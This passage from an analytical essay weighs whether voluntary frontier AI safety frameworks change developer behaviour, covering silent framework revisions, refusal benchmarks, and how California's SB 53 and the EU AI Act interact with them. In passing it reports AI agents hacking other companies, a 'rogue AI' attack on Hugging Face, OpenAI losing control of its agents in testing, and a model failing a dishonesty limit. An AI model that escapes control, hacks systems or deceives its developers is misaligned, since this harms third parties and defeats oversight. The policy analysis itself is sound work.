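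| OpenAI's halt at Critical | Stopping Astra's development until a standard existed | Paused part of the work, then released the model with new safeguards |

### What a revision reveals about a rule

Karnofsky began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and needed a year to get it. This suggests that the rules it dropped had constrained the company, since rules with no force would not have taken so much work to remove. Critics of these revisions disagree, arguing that a company that drops a rule when it becomes burdensome was never bound by it.

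These views are easier to reconcile if the force of a rule is a matter of degree. Let K be the extra cost of keeping the rule, beyond what the company would have done anyway, and R the cost of changing it, including staff time and lost trust. Leaving aside the option of simply breaking the rule, a company that considers only these costs will do this:

keep the rule if K < R; rewrite the rule if K > R

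Suppose rewriting its safety framework would cost a company the equivalent of $200 million (R). The company will spend $50 million on extra safeguards that it would not have bought without the framework, but it will rewrite the framework to avoid a pause that costs $5 billion. The rewrite shows that R was below $5 billion, not that it was zero, and the framework still led the company to buy the safeguards.

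Anthropic's history fits this pattern. The company met ASL-3 with what it considered a reasonable burden, and rewrote the policy before it had to meet the much more demanding requirements of the higher levels. The critics are therefore right that the old policy didn't guarantee the pause it implied. But it may still have affected less demanding decisions, and Karnofsky's complaint that it was distorting the company's work every day implies that it did affect some, for better or worse.

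A year of effort is only a rough measure of R. Anthropic presumably spent some of that year designing the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, which it would have had to do even if nobody had objected to dropping the pause. Karnofsky also had a reason to stress the difficulty, because he was answering people who asked what a commitment is worth if the company can revise it at any time.

The other part of R is lost trust. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that this understates what happened. He wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and that people who pointed out that Anthropic could revise it were often dismissed or insulted. He considers the change a meaningful breach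 of a promise, but he exempts Karnofsky, whose comments he calls clear and consistent.

Habryka is a critic recalling mostly private conversations, but Karnofsky largely agrees about the impression people received, and GovAI adds that Anthropic failed to correct that impression. If employees believed the policy was binding, their belief probably made it more effective inside the company, since people work harder to meet a deadline they think is real. It would also mean that outsiders gave Anthropic credit in advance for a pause it was not going to make. Anthropic may find its next large revision easier, because fewer people will now expect the text to last.

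### How much change readers can see

R also depends on whether readers notice when a company weakens a commitment, because the company loses little trust if they don't. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and compared the changes with what each developer told its readers.

Zhu split the frameworks into 710 individual commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced each one from the earlier version to the later. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence, then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

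The company had published an account of the changes for eight of the pairs. In those pairs, 252 of 392 material changes (64%) were silent by the strict standard, which requires the account to identify both the commitment and the direction of change. By a lenient standard, which accepts a mention of the general type of commitment, 30% were silent. The other four pairs all came from xAI, which had published no account.

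| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Silent, strict standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |

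Some of the silent changes affect thresholds directly. Google DeepMind had defined one of its AI research thresholds by an acceleration such as twice the 2020–2024 rate. It replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates", but described the capability levels as "sharpened" in its announcement. OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for reducing risk in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), but Zhu counted 30 weakened or removed commitments in that revision and only two strengthened ones. OpenAI's claim could still be true of the specific requirements it meant.

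Changelogs left out 70% of the changes that weakened commitments and 52% of those that strengthened them. So the changes most likely to reduce trust in a company were also the hardest to notice. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide them, and changelog writers may simply be more interested in what is new. Anthropic published comparisons marking every edit for five of its revisions, including the one that narrowed ASL-3 security in May 2025, but not for version 3.0, its largest revision.

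Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This is evidence against the strictest form of the selection argument, because developers that had promised only what they already planned would have had little reason to loosen so much of it. But the 75% excludes 173 new commitments. If these count as strengthening, about 250 changes made the frameworks stricter and 230 made them looser. Neither total is a good measure of how much the frameworks changed, because dropping one item from a list counts the same as dropping a major safeguard, and a new commitment may describe something the company already does.

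The coding also depends on judgment. Claude models did the first pass and the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and in which direction they went, but much less on whether a company had announced them. In a sample of fifty commitments, their strict silent rates were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%. The exact rates are uncertain, but weakening predominated in every check. Its share fell to 70% in a check that excluded changes pointing in both directions.

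Zhu compared texts, so the study can't show whether practice also weakened. GovAI found that version 3.0 left Anthropic's existing safeguards in place but loosened many commitments about future ones. We would expect this if companies keep the rules that are easy to meet and already met, and rewrite the burdensome ones before they apply.

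## Do developers with frameworks behave differently from those without?

If companies keep only the rules they can easily meet, developers with frameworks may behave much like those without. Comparing the two groups can help test this, and because developers adopted frameworks at different times, there is a rough natural experiment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks by May 2024. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2025.

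Some developers still had no public framework in June 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) names DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France. Z.ai and Mistral had promised one in Seoul. The three Chinese companies had signed a general safety pledge in China. Neither the Index nor METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve companies' frameworks covers Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi.

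### What the companies publish

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its Index, seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators. The evidence the institute collected on each company's main model is more useful here than the grades.

| Company | Public framework | Published tests for dangerous abilities | Outside testing before release | Weights of top model |
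|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Since 2023 | Biology, cyber, AI research, misalignment, manipulation | UK government institute | Closed |
| OpenAI | Since 2023 | Biology, cyber, AI research, misalignment | Five organisations, two of them governmental | Closed |
| Google DeepMind | Since 2024 | Biology, cyber, AI research, misalignment, manipulation | Three organisations | Closed |
| Meta | Since 2025 | Biology, cyber, loss of control | Several organisations | Closed |
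| xAI | Since 2025 | Biology, cyber, deception | None reported | Closed |
| DeepSeek | None | None | None reported | Open |
| Z.ai | None | None | None, by its own account | Open |
| Alibaba | None | None | None reported | Closed |
| Mistral | None | None | None reported | Open |

All five companies with frameworks publish tests for dangerous abilities, and none of the other four do. Z.ai reported a score on a hacking benchmark, but as a measure of skill rather than risk. The companies without frameworks may test privately, so the table shows a difference in disclosure and probably, though not certainly, a difference in testing.

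xAI often looks more like the companies without frameworks. It named no outside testers for Grok 4.1, and its programme for rewarding people who report flaws excludes the model's behaviour. Anthropic, by contrast, pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak.

Incident disclosure doesn't closely follow the dates when developers adopted their frameworks. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body, but it published nine reports on misuse of its models between February 2024 and February 2026. The first came two months after it adopted its framework. The earliest misuse report the Index lists for Anthropic came in March 2025, a year and a half after the company adopted its policy. The reviewers gave xAI a D for information sharing in general, the same grade as Z.ai and Alibaba.

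### Refusing dangerous requests

Benchmarks let us compare safeguards without relying on what companies choose to disclose. The Index reports three relevant ones. HarmBench measures resistance to jailbreaks. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses a wide range of harmful requests, from fraud to privacy violations. A set of hazardous virology questions is closest to what frameworks cover. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explains that lower scores on its risk tests are safer, so the last column shows the share refused, calculated as 100 minus the published virology score. Meta's model has no results.

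| Company | HarmBench (maximum 1) | AIR-Bench (maximum 1) | Virology questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.94 | 0.86 | 58% |
| OpenAI | 0.99 | 0.93 | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.5% |
| xAI | 0.91 | 0.77 | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0% |
| Z.ai | 0.80 | 0.94 | 2% |
| Alibaba | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.5% |
| Mistral | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0% |

Companies without frameworks can clearly build models that refuse. Z.ai has the best AIR-Bench score of all, and Alibaba ties with OpenAI on HarmBench. The four companies with frameworks average 0.83 on AIR-Bench and the four without average 0.75, but that gap is entirely due to Mistral. The three Chinese companies average 0.86. (Google's 0.77 may be an error, since it is lower than all four of the component scores printed below it.)

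On virology, by contrast, companies with frameworks refused 33% of the questions on average, and the others refused about 1%. AIR-Bench can serve as a rough negative control, because most of its requests fall outside any framework. Subtracting its 9-point gap from the 32-point virology gap leaves 23 points that general willingness to refuse doesn't explain.

This is some evidence that frameworks direct effort towards the dangers they cover. But nearly all of the difference comes from Anthropic and xAI. Google DeepMind adopted a framework early, but its model refused as rarely as Alibaba's. The company had placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below even the alert level for biological and chemical weapons, so its framework gave it little reason to block these questions.

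Testing a model only once can also mislead. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the same Gemini model's refusals on another set of dangerous biology questions rose by almost 30% within three months, after Google added a filter to the model's API.

### The same companies before they adopted

Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are a better comparison for the early adopters than Mistral or DeepSeek, because they are large American companies that later published frameworks too. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all three at the end of 2024, shortly before they published their frameworks.

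The study covers the sixteen companies that had signed the White House commitments by then. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team resolved their disagreements. They accepted only evidence that the company itself had published, so a company that kept a promise but published no evidence of it scored zero. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking.

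The average score was 53%, ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. Protection of model weights was the weakest area, averaging 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Signing two months earlier can hardly explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better, which would be a selection effect.

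The same scores give a rough estimate of the effect of frameworks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which already had frameworks, averaged 80%, while the other thirteen signatories averaged 47%, a gap of 33 points. But the gap falls to 11 points, or about three of the 30 indicators, if the three are compared only with Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which averaged 69%.

Even those 11 points may overstate the effect on conduct. The researchers gave points based on documents, including frameworks, so a company could raise its score by describing a practice it already had. Microsoft scored 73% without a framework.

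### Ratings of the documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve of the frameworks themselves against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. A company that matched its best-scoring rival on each criterion would reach 54%, so most could promise much more by adopting commitments that others have already made. Under many frameworks, a company "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, but it is unclear who makes the final decision.

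Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these scores measure the text of the frameworks, not how companies behave. A company could double its score by writing bolder promises and then ignoring them, and a company with excellent safeguards but a vague document would score badly. At most, a low score suggests that the framework's rules leave managers free to do what they would have done anyway.

Judging developers by public documents can also miss frameworks that aren't published. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, which according to Stelling and colleagues requires signatories to give European officials a framework, so it may have one that outsiders can't see.

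The Index's overall grades reflect both what companies write and what they do. On its scale, where an A is worth 4, the three early adopters average 2.3, Meta and xAI 1.0, and the four companies without frameworks 0.6. But using these grades to show that frameworks improve conduct would be partly circular, because the quality of a company's framework makes up one of the six equally weighted domains, and signing the Seoul commitments is an indicator in another.

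xAI's position is more informative because the bias runs in its favour. Despite credit for its framework, it ranks below Z.ai and Alibaba. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), xAI had 1.17 and DeepSeek 1.02. By the summer they had fallen to 0.65 and 0.47, almost the same drop with a framework as without. The institute had added indicators for military use and safety incidents in the meantime, so neither company's conduct necessarily worsened by that much.

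### Comparing changes instead of levels

Difference-in-differences is meant to deal with companies that were unlike each other from the start. It takes the adopter's improvement and subtracts the improvement of a company that did not adopt:

effect = (adopter after − adopter before) − (non-adopter after − non-adopter before)

Any fixed difference between the companies, such as their founders' attitude to risk, cancels out. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the framework both companies would have changed by the same amount.

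xAI and DeepSeek make a possible pair. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, a month before it finished its framework. In benchmark results that the Future of Life Institute (2025) retrieved that November, Grok 4 scored 0.40 on HarmBench and DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.47. By May 2026 Grok 4.3 scored 0.91 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0.68. So:

effect = (0.91 − 0.40) − (0.68 − 0.47) = 0.51 − 0.21 = 0.30

Taken literally, the HarmBench result means that the framework raised xAI's resistance to jailbreaks by 30 points. This is at least plausible, since the framework lists vulnerability to jailbreaks as a concern. But HarmBench is one of a suite of five tests, and the same calculation gives quite different answers on the other four.

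| Test | Change at xAI | Change at DeepSeek | Estimated "effect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (jailbreaks) | +0.51 | +0.21 | +0.30 |
| BBQ (social bias) | −0.31 | −0.48 | +0.17 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (plainly harmful requests) | +0.06 | 0.00 | +0.06 |
| XSTest (balance of helpfulness and caution) | −0.01 | −0.05 | +0.04 |
| AnthropicRedTeam (hostile prompts) | −0.07 | +0.02 | −0.09 |

xAI's framework is about catastrophic harm and has no obvious bearing on social bias, yet BBQ shows an "effect" more than half as large as HarmBench's. The likely cause is a fault in the measurement. Google's score on BBQ went from 0.96 to exactly zero, which looks more like answers in a format the scoring program could not read than like a sudden collapse. On AnthropicRedTeam, which also tests resistance to hostile users, the estimate is negative. With only two companies, errors of this size don't average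 out.

The "before" measurement is also doubtful. xAI had published a draft framework in February 2025, so its staff might already have been working towards it when they built Grok 4. Separately, people reportedly used Grok to make sexual images of real people, including minors, and the scandal gave xAI a strong reason to tighten its safeguards regardless of its framework.

Meta would be a natural second case, but without benchmark results for its new model, Muse Spark, there is no "after" figure.

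### Staggered adoption

Because companies adopted frameworks at different times, a researcher could pool many such comparisons. For example, Microsoft had not yet published a framework in 2024, so its behavior that year can be used to estimate what Anthropic would have done without one.

Using early adopters as the comparison for late ones is riskier. Suppose, with invented figures, that a framework improves a safeguard by 10 points in its first year and 20 more in its second, and that nothing else changes. In the year when a late adopter gains its first 10 points, an early adopter in its second year gains 20. Subtracting the early adopter's gain from the late adopter's gives 10 − 20 = −10, so the framework seems to do harm although it helped both companies.

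Google's HarmBench score rose by 0.22 between the two dates, almost as much as DeepSeek's. Using Google as the comparison for xAI gives an estimate of 0.29 instead of 0.30. This agreement is only limited support for the estimate, because Google had had a framework since 2024 and some of its rise may have come from that. Using Anthropic would give 0.49, mainly because it already scored 0.92 and had little room to improve.

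### Why the trends would have differed anyway

Parallel trends would be a strong assumption for these companies even with perfect measurements. xAI started from a low score and had easy improvements to make, as any developer does when it first takes jailbreaks seriously.

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral release the weights of their best models. Anyone can retrain such a model to stop refusing, so these companies gain less from building good filters. Comparing only companies with closed weights would remove this difference, but it could also hide part of the effect of frameworks if they lead companies to keep weights closed. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 but not those of Muse Spark, and its framework may have contributed to that decision. The reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to risk changed after a leadership reshuffle, and this change could explain both the closed weights and the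 added testing.

Distance from the frontier also affects what developers do. DeepSeek did not have a top-ten model when the institute chose its companies. A developer whose models are weaker than its rivals' has less to test for, and can argue that a criminal would use a rival's model instead. Even if it had a framework, its models might not have reached any thresholds.

Chinese developers are also subject to different laws. They must complete security assessments before release, and regulators expect their models to refuse certain content, which may explain the high AIR-Bench scores of Z.ai and Alibaba. No binding national rule in China covers frontier risks such as help with biological weapons, which is consistent with their models' failure to refuse the virology questions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) acknowledged that its focus on self-governance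 suits Chinese companies poorly for this reason. If the law made their models refuse more requests in general, the 23 points left after the AIR-Bench subtraction overstate the effect of frameworks.

Spillover biases the comparison in the opposite direction. If DeepSeek improved partly by copying companies with frameworks, subtracting its progress from xAI's understates how much xAI's framework helped.

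### Bounds and awkward cases

The comparison can still limit the range of plausible effects. Four of the five companies with frameworks report outside testing, compared with none of the four without, a gap of 80 percentage points. But OpenAI and Anthropic were working with outside testers before anyone had published a framework. If those two would have continued anyway, and if a framework never discourages a company from outside testing, then frameworks account for outside testing at no more than two of the five companies, and the effect on adopters is between 0 and 40 percentage points.

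The same reasoning gives a range of 0 to 100 points for companies without frameworks. None of them reports outside testing, and the comparison doesn't show how many would start if they had to write a framework.

Individual cases pose problems for both sides. Supporters of frameworks have to explain why Alibaba's models resist jailbreaks as well as OpenAI's, why Microsoft kept most of its White House commitments before it had a framework, and why xAI has a framework but reports no outside testing. They can fairly answer that frameworks address catastrophic risks, and that Alibaba's safeguards against those risks are weak.

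Those who doubt that frameworks change behaviour have to explain why none of the four companies without one publishes any tests for dangerous abilities. If customers, reputation and conviction were enough to produce such tests, at least one of the four might be expected to have them. Alibaba is particularly hard for sceptics to explain. It can evidently train a model to refuse, and it keeps the weights of its best model closed, yet that model answers nearly every hazardous virology question. A sceptic can reply that Alibaba's leaders worry less about biological weapons than Anthropic's do, and that this is also why they never wrote a framework.

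Studying a company with models as strong as Anthropic's, closed weights and no framework would be a much better test of both views. No such company exists, because the three developers with the strongest models were also the first three to adopt frameworks.

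## Can the effects of voluntary frameworks be separated from those of law?

The effects of frameworks and laws can be separated fairly well for safeguards built before mid-2025, but only partly for later ones. The three developers that adopted frameworks first are also the main targets of the laws that now require them. Since August 2025, a safety practice at one of these companies may come from its own policy, a legal duty, or the expectation of a future one.

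### What became mandatory

A law can require a developer to publish a framework, to follow it, or to reach a given level of safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes the first two duties. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased model weights.

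The developer decides how much to promise on each topic. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could probably satisfy the item on outside assessment by stating that it uses no outside assessors.

SB 53 imposes other duties that overlap with what frameworks already promised. Large developers must publish a report on catastrophic risks with each new model and send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

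New York's RAISE Act copies California's framework language, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and lets a new state office write further rules. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it can have influenced developers so far only if they acted in anticipation of it. Illinois has also enacted a law on frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

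The European Union comes closest to requiring a level of safety. Since August 2, 2025, its AI Act has required providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Safety and Security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice describes how to do this. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's X, which had merged with xAI, signed only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign, but the act still applies to it.

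For the first year, the European Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. It gained that power on August 2, 2026. It can now demand access to a model, require safeguards, or have a model withdrawn, according to its publication *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A later amendment postponed the act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule.

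| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models trained with over 10^25 operations | Developers with models over 10^26 operations and revenue over $500 million | Same thresholds as California |
| In force | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Publish a framework | Code signatories give one to officials | Yes | Yes |
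| Follow it | Yes, for Code signatories | Yes | Yes |
| Reach a level of safety | Must reduce systemic risks, with no numerical limit | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a large company, the EU's maximum penalty is far higher than California's. Gallagher put Anthropic's annual revenue at nearly $20 billion in early 2026. On that figure, California's maximum penalty equals about 26 minutes of revenue and the EU's about 11 days.

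### Why a law hides a framework's effect

Let Y(F, L) be 1 if a developer follows a practice and 0 if it does not, where F is 1 if it has a voluntary framework and L is 1 if a law requires the practice. Then:

effect of the framework before the law = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

effect of the framework after the law = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

A company that obeys the law will follow the practice with or without a framework, so the framework's effect once the law applies is 1 − 1 = 0, even if its effect before the law was 1. For example, a framework may have been the only reason a company published its test results in 2024 but make no difference to whether it publishes them in 2026. A researcher who compares 2023 with 2026 measures Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), the combined effect of the framework and the law.

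To separate them, one would want to observe companies in all four situations.

| | No law in force | Law in force |
|---|---|---|
| No public framework | OpenAI testing GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023 | Mistral since August 2025 |
| Public framework | Anthropic activating ASL-3 in May 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind since August 2025 |

Mistral helps separate the two effects because it has signed the Code but publishes no framework of its own. It has published no tests, and its model failed to refuse hazardous virology questions. This suggests that EU duties that were not yet enforceable did not produce the practices outsiders can see at companies with frameworks. But Mistral may have shown officials unpublished tests, and it was further from the frontier than those companies.

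The law also complicates the earlier comparison between xAI and DeepSeek. xAI published its finished framework 18 days after the EU duties began, and California's SB 53 took effect between the two measurements of xAI's models. SB 53 presumably put more pressure on an American company than on a Chinese one, so some of the apparent 30-point improvement in jailbreak resistance could come from the law.

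### When did developers begin to expect a law?

Developers can change their behaviour before a law applies. This anticipation effect makes the law's starting date a poor dividing line between its effects and those of a voluntary framework. Suppose a company's reporting scores 40 points before it adopts a framework, 58 when a bill is introduced and 70 when the bill takes effect. Attributing the whole increase to the framework gives an effect of 30 points. If the last 12 points came from preparing for the bill, the framework can account for at most 18.

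For SB 53, the expectation of these particular duties can be dated quite closely. The bill dates from January 2025 but became a transparency mandate only on July 9, when Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments based on the work of experts convened by the governor (Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Governor Newsom signed it that September.

Less definite expectations of regulation go back much further. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by Wiener, in 2024, the same year the AI Act became law. The first frameworks appeared when strict regulation seemed most likely, so developers with frameworks could never safely assume that regulation would not follow. Developers may even have written frameworks partly to influence the rules or make them seem unnecessary.

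A law can also have less effect if developers expect it to be overridden. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws without replacing them with a federal requirement to have a safety framework. A developer that expected Congress to do this had less reason to invest in complying with SB 53.

### Safeguards that came before the duties

Anthropic and OpenAI built their biological safeguards before the new duties applied. OpenAI was running its filter in April 2025, and Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May, about ten weeks before the EU duties began and more than a year before the Commission could enforce them. The framework provisions of SB 53 did not yet exist, so neither company could have been responding to them.

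The AI Act is harder to rule out as an explanation, because both companies knew its timetable. But a developer preparing only for the EU had little reason to hurry, since officials planned to start with discussions about compliance. The act also didn't require the kind of classifier that Anthropic built. The classifier's existence in May 2025 is therefore better evidence that frameworks had an effect than anything Anthropic began in 2026, although the company's convictions could also explain it.

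### Anthropic's two documents

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, considers the compliance document significantly thinner. Gallagher says it defines risk levels but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

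If Gallagher is right, the difference between the two documents shows roughly what Anthropic promises beyond its legal obligations. However, the law itself may have caused some of the difference. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, so adding a promise to the legal document creates a risk of penalties that making the same promise elsewhere does not. Careful lawyers would therefore keep the legal document short even if the company intended to do everything in the longer one.

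The voluntary policy is also partly subject to the law. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whether or not they appear in the compliance document. Anthropic would therefore take a legal risk if it published a voluntary policy that it meant to ignore.

The law also covers some risks that the voluntary policy leaves out. GovAI found that version 3.0 of the policy removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes all of these, although it counts cyberattacks only if they happen without meaningful human oversight and do enough damage. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills, which neither its voluntary policy nor SB 53 required. But by April 2026 SB 53 did require Anthropic to have a framework covering large cyberattacks, which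 slightly weakens the evidence from this case.

Mythos Preview's system card is also harder to attribute to the voluntary policy than Claude Opus 4's. SB 53 counts a model as deployed once outsiders can use it, unless their access is mainly for helping to develop or evaluate it. Because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners to secure their software, the law required the company to publish a summary of its risk assessments.

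### Differences between companies under the same law

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all subject to the EU rules and SB 53, so those laws alone cannot explain why one of them does something the others don't. For example, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports. GovAI thinks their contents broadly match what companies must already send to officials in California and Europe, which suggests that Anthropic would have had to do much of the analysis anyway. But California keeps those submissions confidential, and in early 2026 GovAI knew of no other frontier developer that published its reasoning about internal models in such a structured way.

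The policy therefore probably explains why the reports are published, and perhaps some of their depth. The same is true of the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic says gives the public much more detail than existing laws require. But both are disclosures, and a company could publish them without making any model safer.

Companies that the laws don't cover would be a better comparison, but few are suitable. Most developers too small for SB 53 are also too far from the frontier to face the same decisions. DeepSeek and Z.ai are harder for American officials to regulate, but they have no public frameworks. No developer near the frontier both has a detailed voluntary policy and falls outside these laws.

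### Promises dropped after the law applied

SB 53 did not make existing promises permanent, since it lets a large developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect. That promise was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, so even the publication rule may not have applied. xAI's framework of June 2026 similarly omitted the limit on dishonesty that one of its models had failed to meet.

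Anthropic's decision to keep its ASL-3 safeguards is more informative. SB 53 requires no particular classifier, and Anthropic was already rewriting its policy, so it could have reduced its commitments to what California required. But customers, reputation or the EU rules could also explain why it kept the safeguards, and withdrawing a working safeguard would have been more embarrassing than abandoning a future one.

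The laws could still make it harder for developers to retreat from their commitments later. Zhu's study of framework revisions shows little sign of this so far, since the share of silent changes fell in Google DeepMind's 2026 revision but rose in Anthropic's.

### Alleged breaches and the first enforcement

In February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, the Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed safeguards against misalignment. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. OpenAI had concluded from proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, that the model lacked the long-range autonomy that, on its reading, would make those safeguards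 necessary.

The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure, because an earlier, less capable model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, found the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company may choose and change its own plan, but must follow it and be honest about it.

OpenAI now has a separate document for its legal duties, so a breach of the Preparedness Framework would break the legal duty to follow a framework only if the disputed safeguard was also part of OpenAI's legal framework at the time. California's Attorney General, the only official who can sue under SB 53's framework provisions, would not confirm or deny an investigation.

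SB 53 did not cover the much more serious attack on Hugging Face that July. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state did not think the attack met the law's threshold for reporting. The law's definition of a reportable incident mostly requires injury or death, or harm on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape control, but only if the deception markedly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

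California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the attack anyway, in November 2026. The front page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a nuisance statute, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how securely it tested its models and failed to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

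California's unfair competition law is decades older than any safety framework. If it can hold a company liable for misleading safety assurances, even the frameworks of 2023 had some legal force and could influence managers partly through fear of a lawsuit. That fear would be part of a framework's effect, because a company that had made no such assurances would have less to be sued over.

European enforcement has also begun. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies, and that lawyers disagreed about how far the AI Act reached. OpenAI paused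 some Astra work five days after the Commission's new powers took effect, so those powers are another possible cause of the pause. OpenAI cited its own framework, not the EU, but facing a new regulator gave it an additional reason to be cautious.

### Do the laws count as an effect of frameworks?

Frameworks clearly influenced the text of the laws. In its findings for SB 53, the California legislature described frameworks as an industry best practice that the major developers had already adopted voluntarily, but said that not all of these developers reported consistently enough. Anthropic says the principles behind voluntary standards, including its own, helped inform the laws in California, New York and the EU.

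Whether this counts as an effect depends on the decision someone faces. A company deciding whether to keep its own policy should leave the laws out, since they will remain in force either way. For a judgment on the whole experiment with frameworks, the laws belong in the calculation, but only to the extent that they differ from what legislators would otherwise have passed:

effect through legislation = effect of the actual law − expected effect of the law that would have replaced it

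Without voluntary frameworks, legislators might have passed nothing. Gallagher argues that bills could pass only if they built on the industry's existing approach. Alternatively, SB 53 might have remained a narrower bill, without the framework provisions that Wiener added in July 2025.

Voluntary frameworks may also have prevented stricter laws, if they gave officials a respectable weaker option. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened SB 53. Pho writes that Wiener still thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's governor said the legislature's original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and secured amendments that brought it into line with California's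 law.

SB 1047 came after the first frameworks and would also have required developers to write and implement safety plans, so it isn't a clean example of what legislators would have written without frameworks. It does show that California's legislature was willing to go further than SB 53, and that the governor wasn't.

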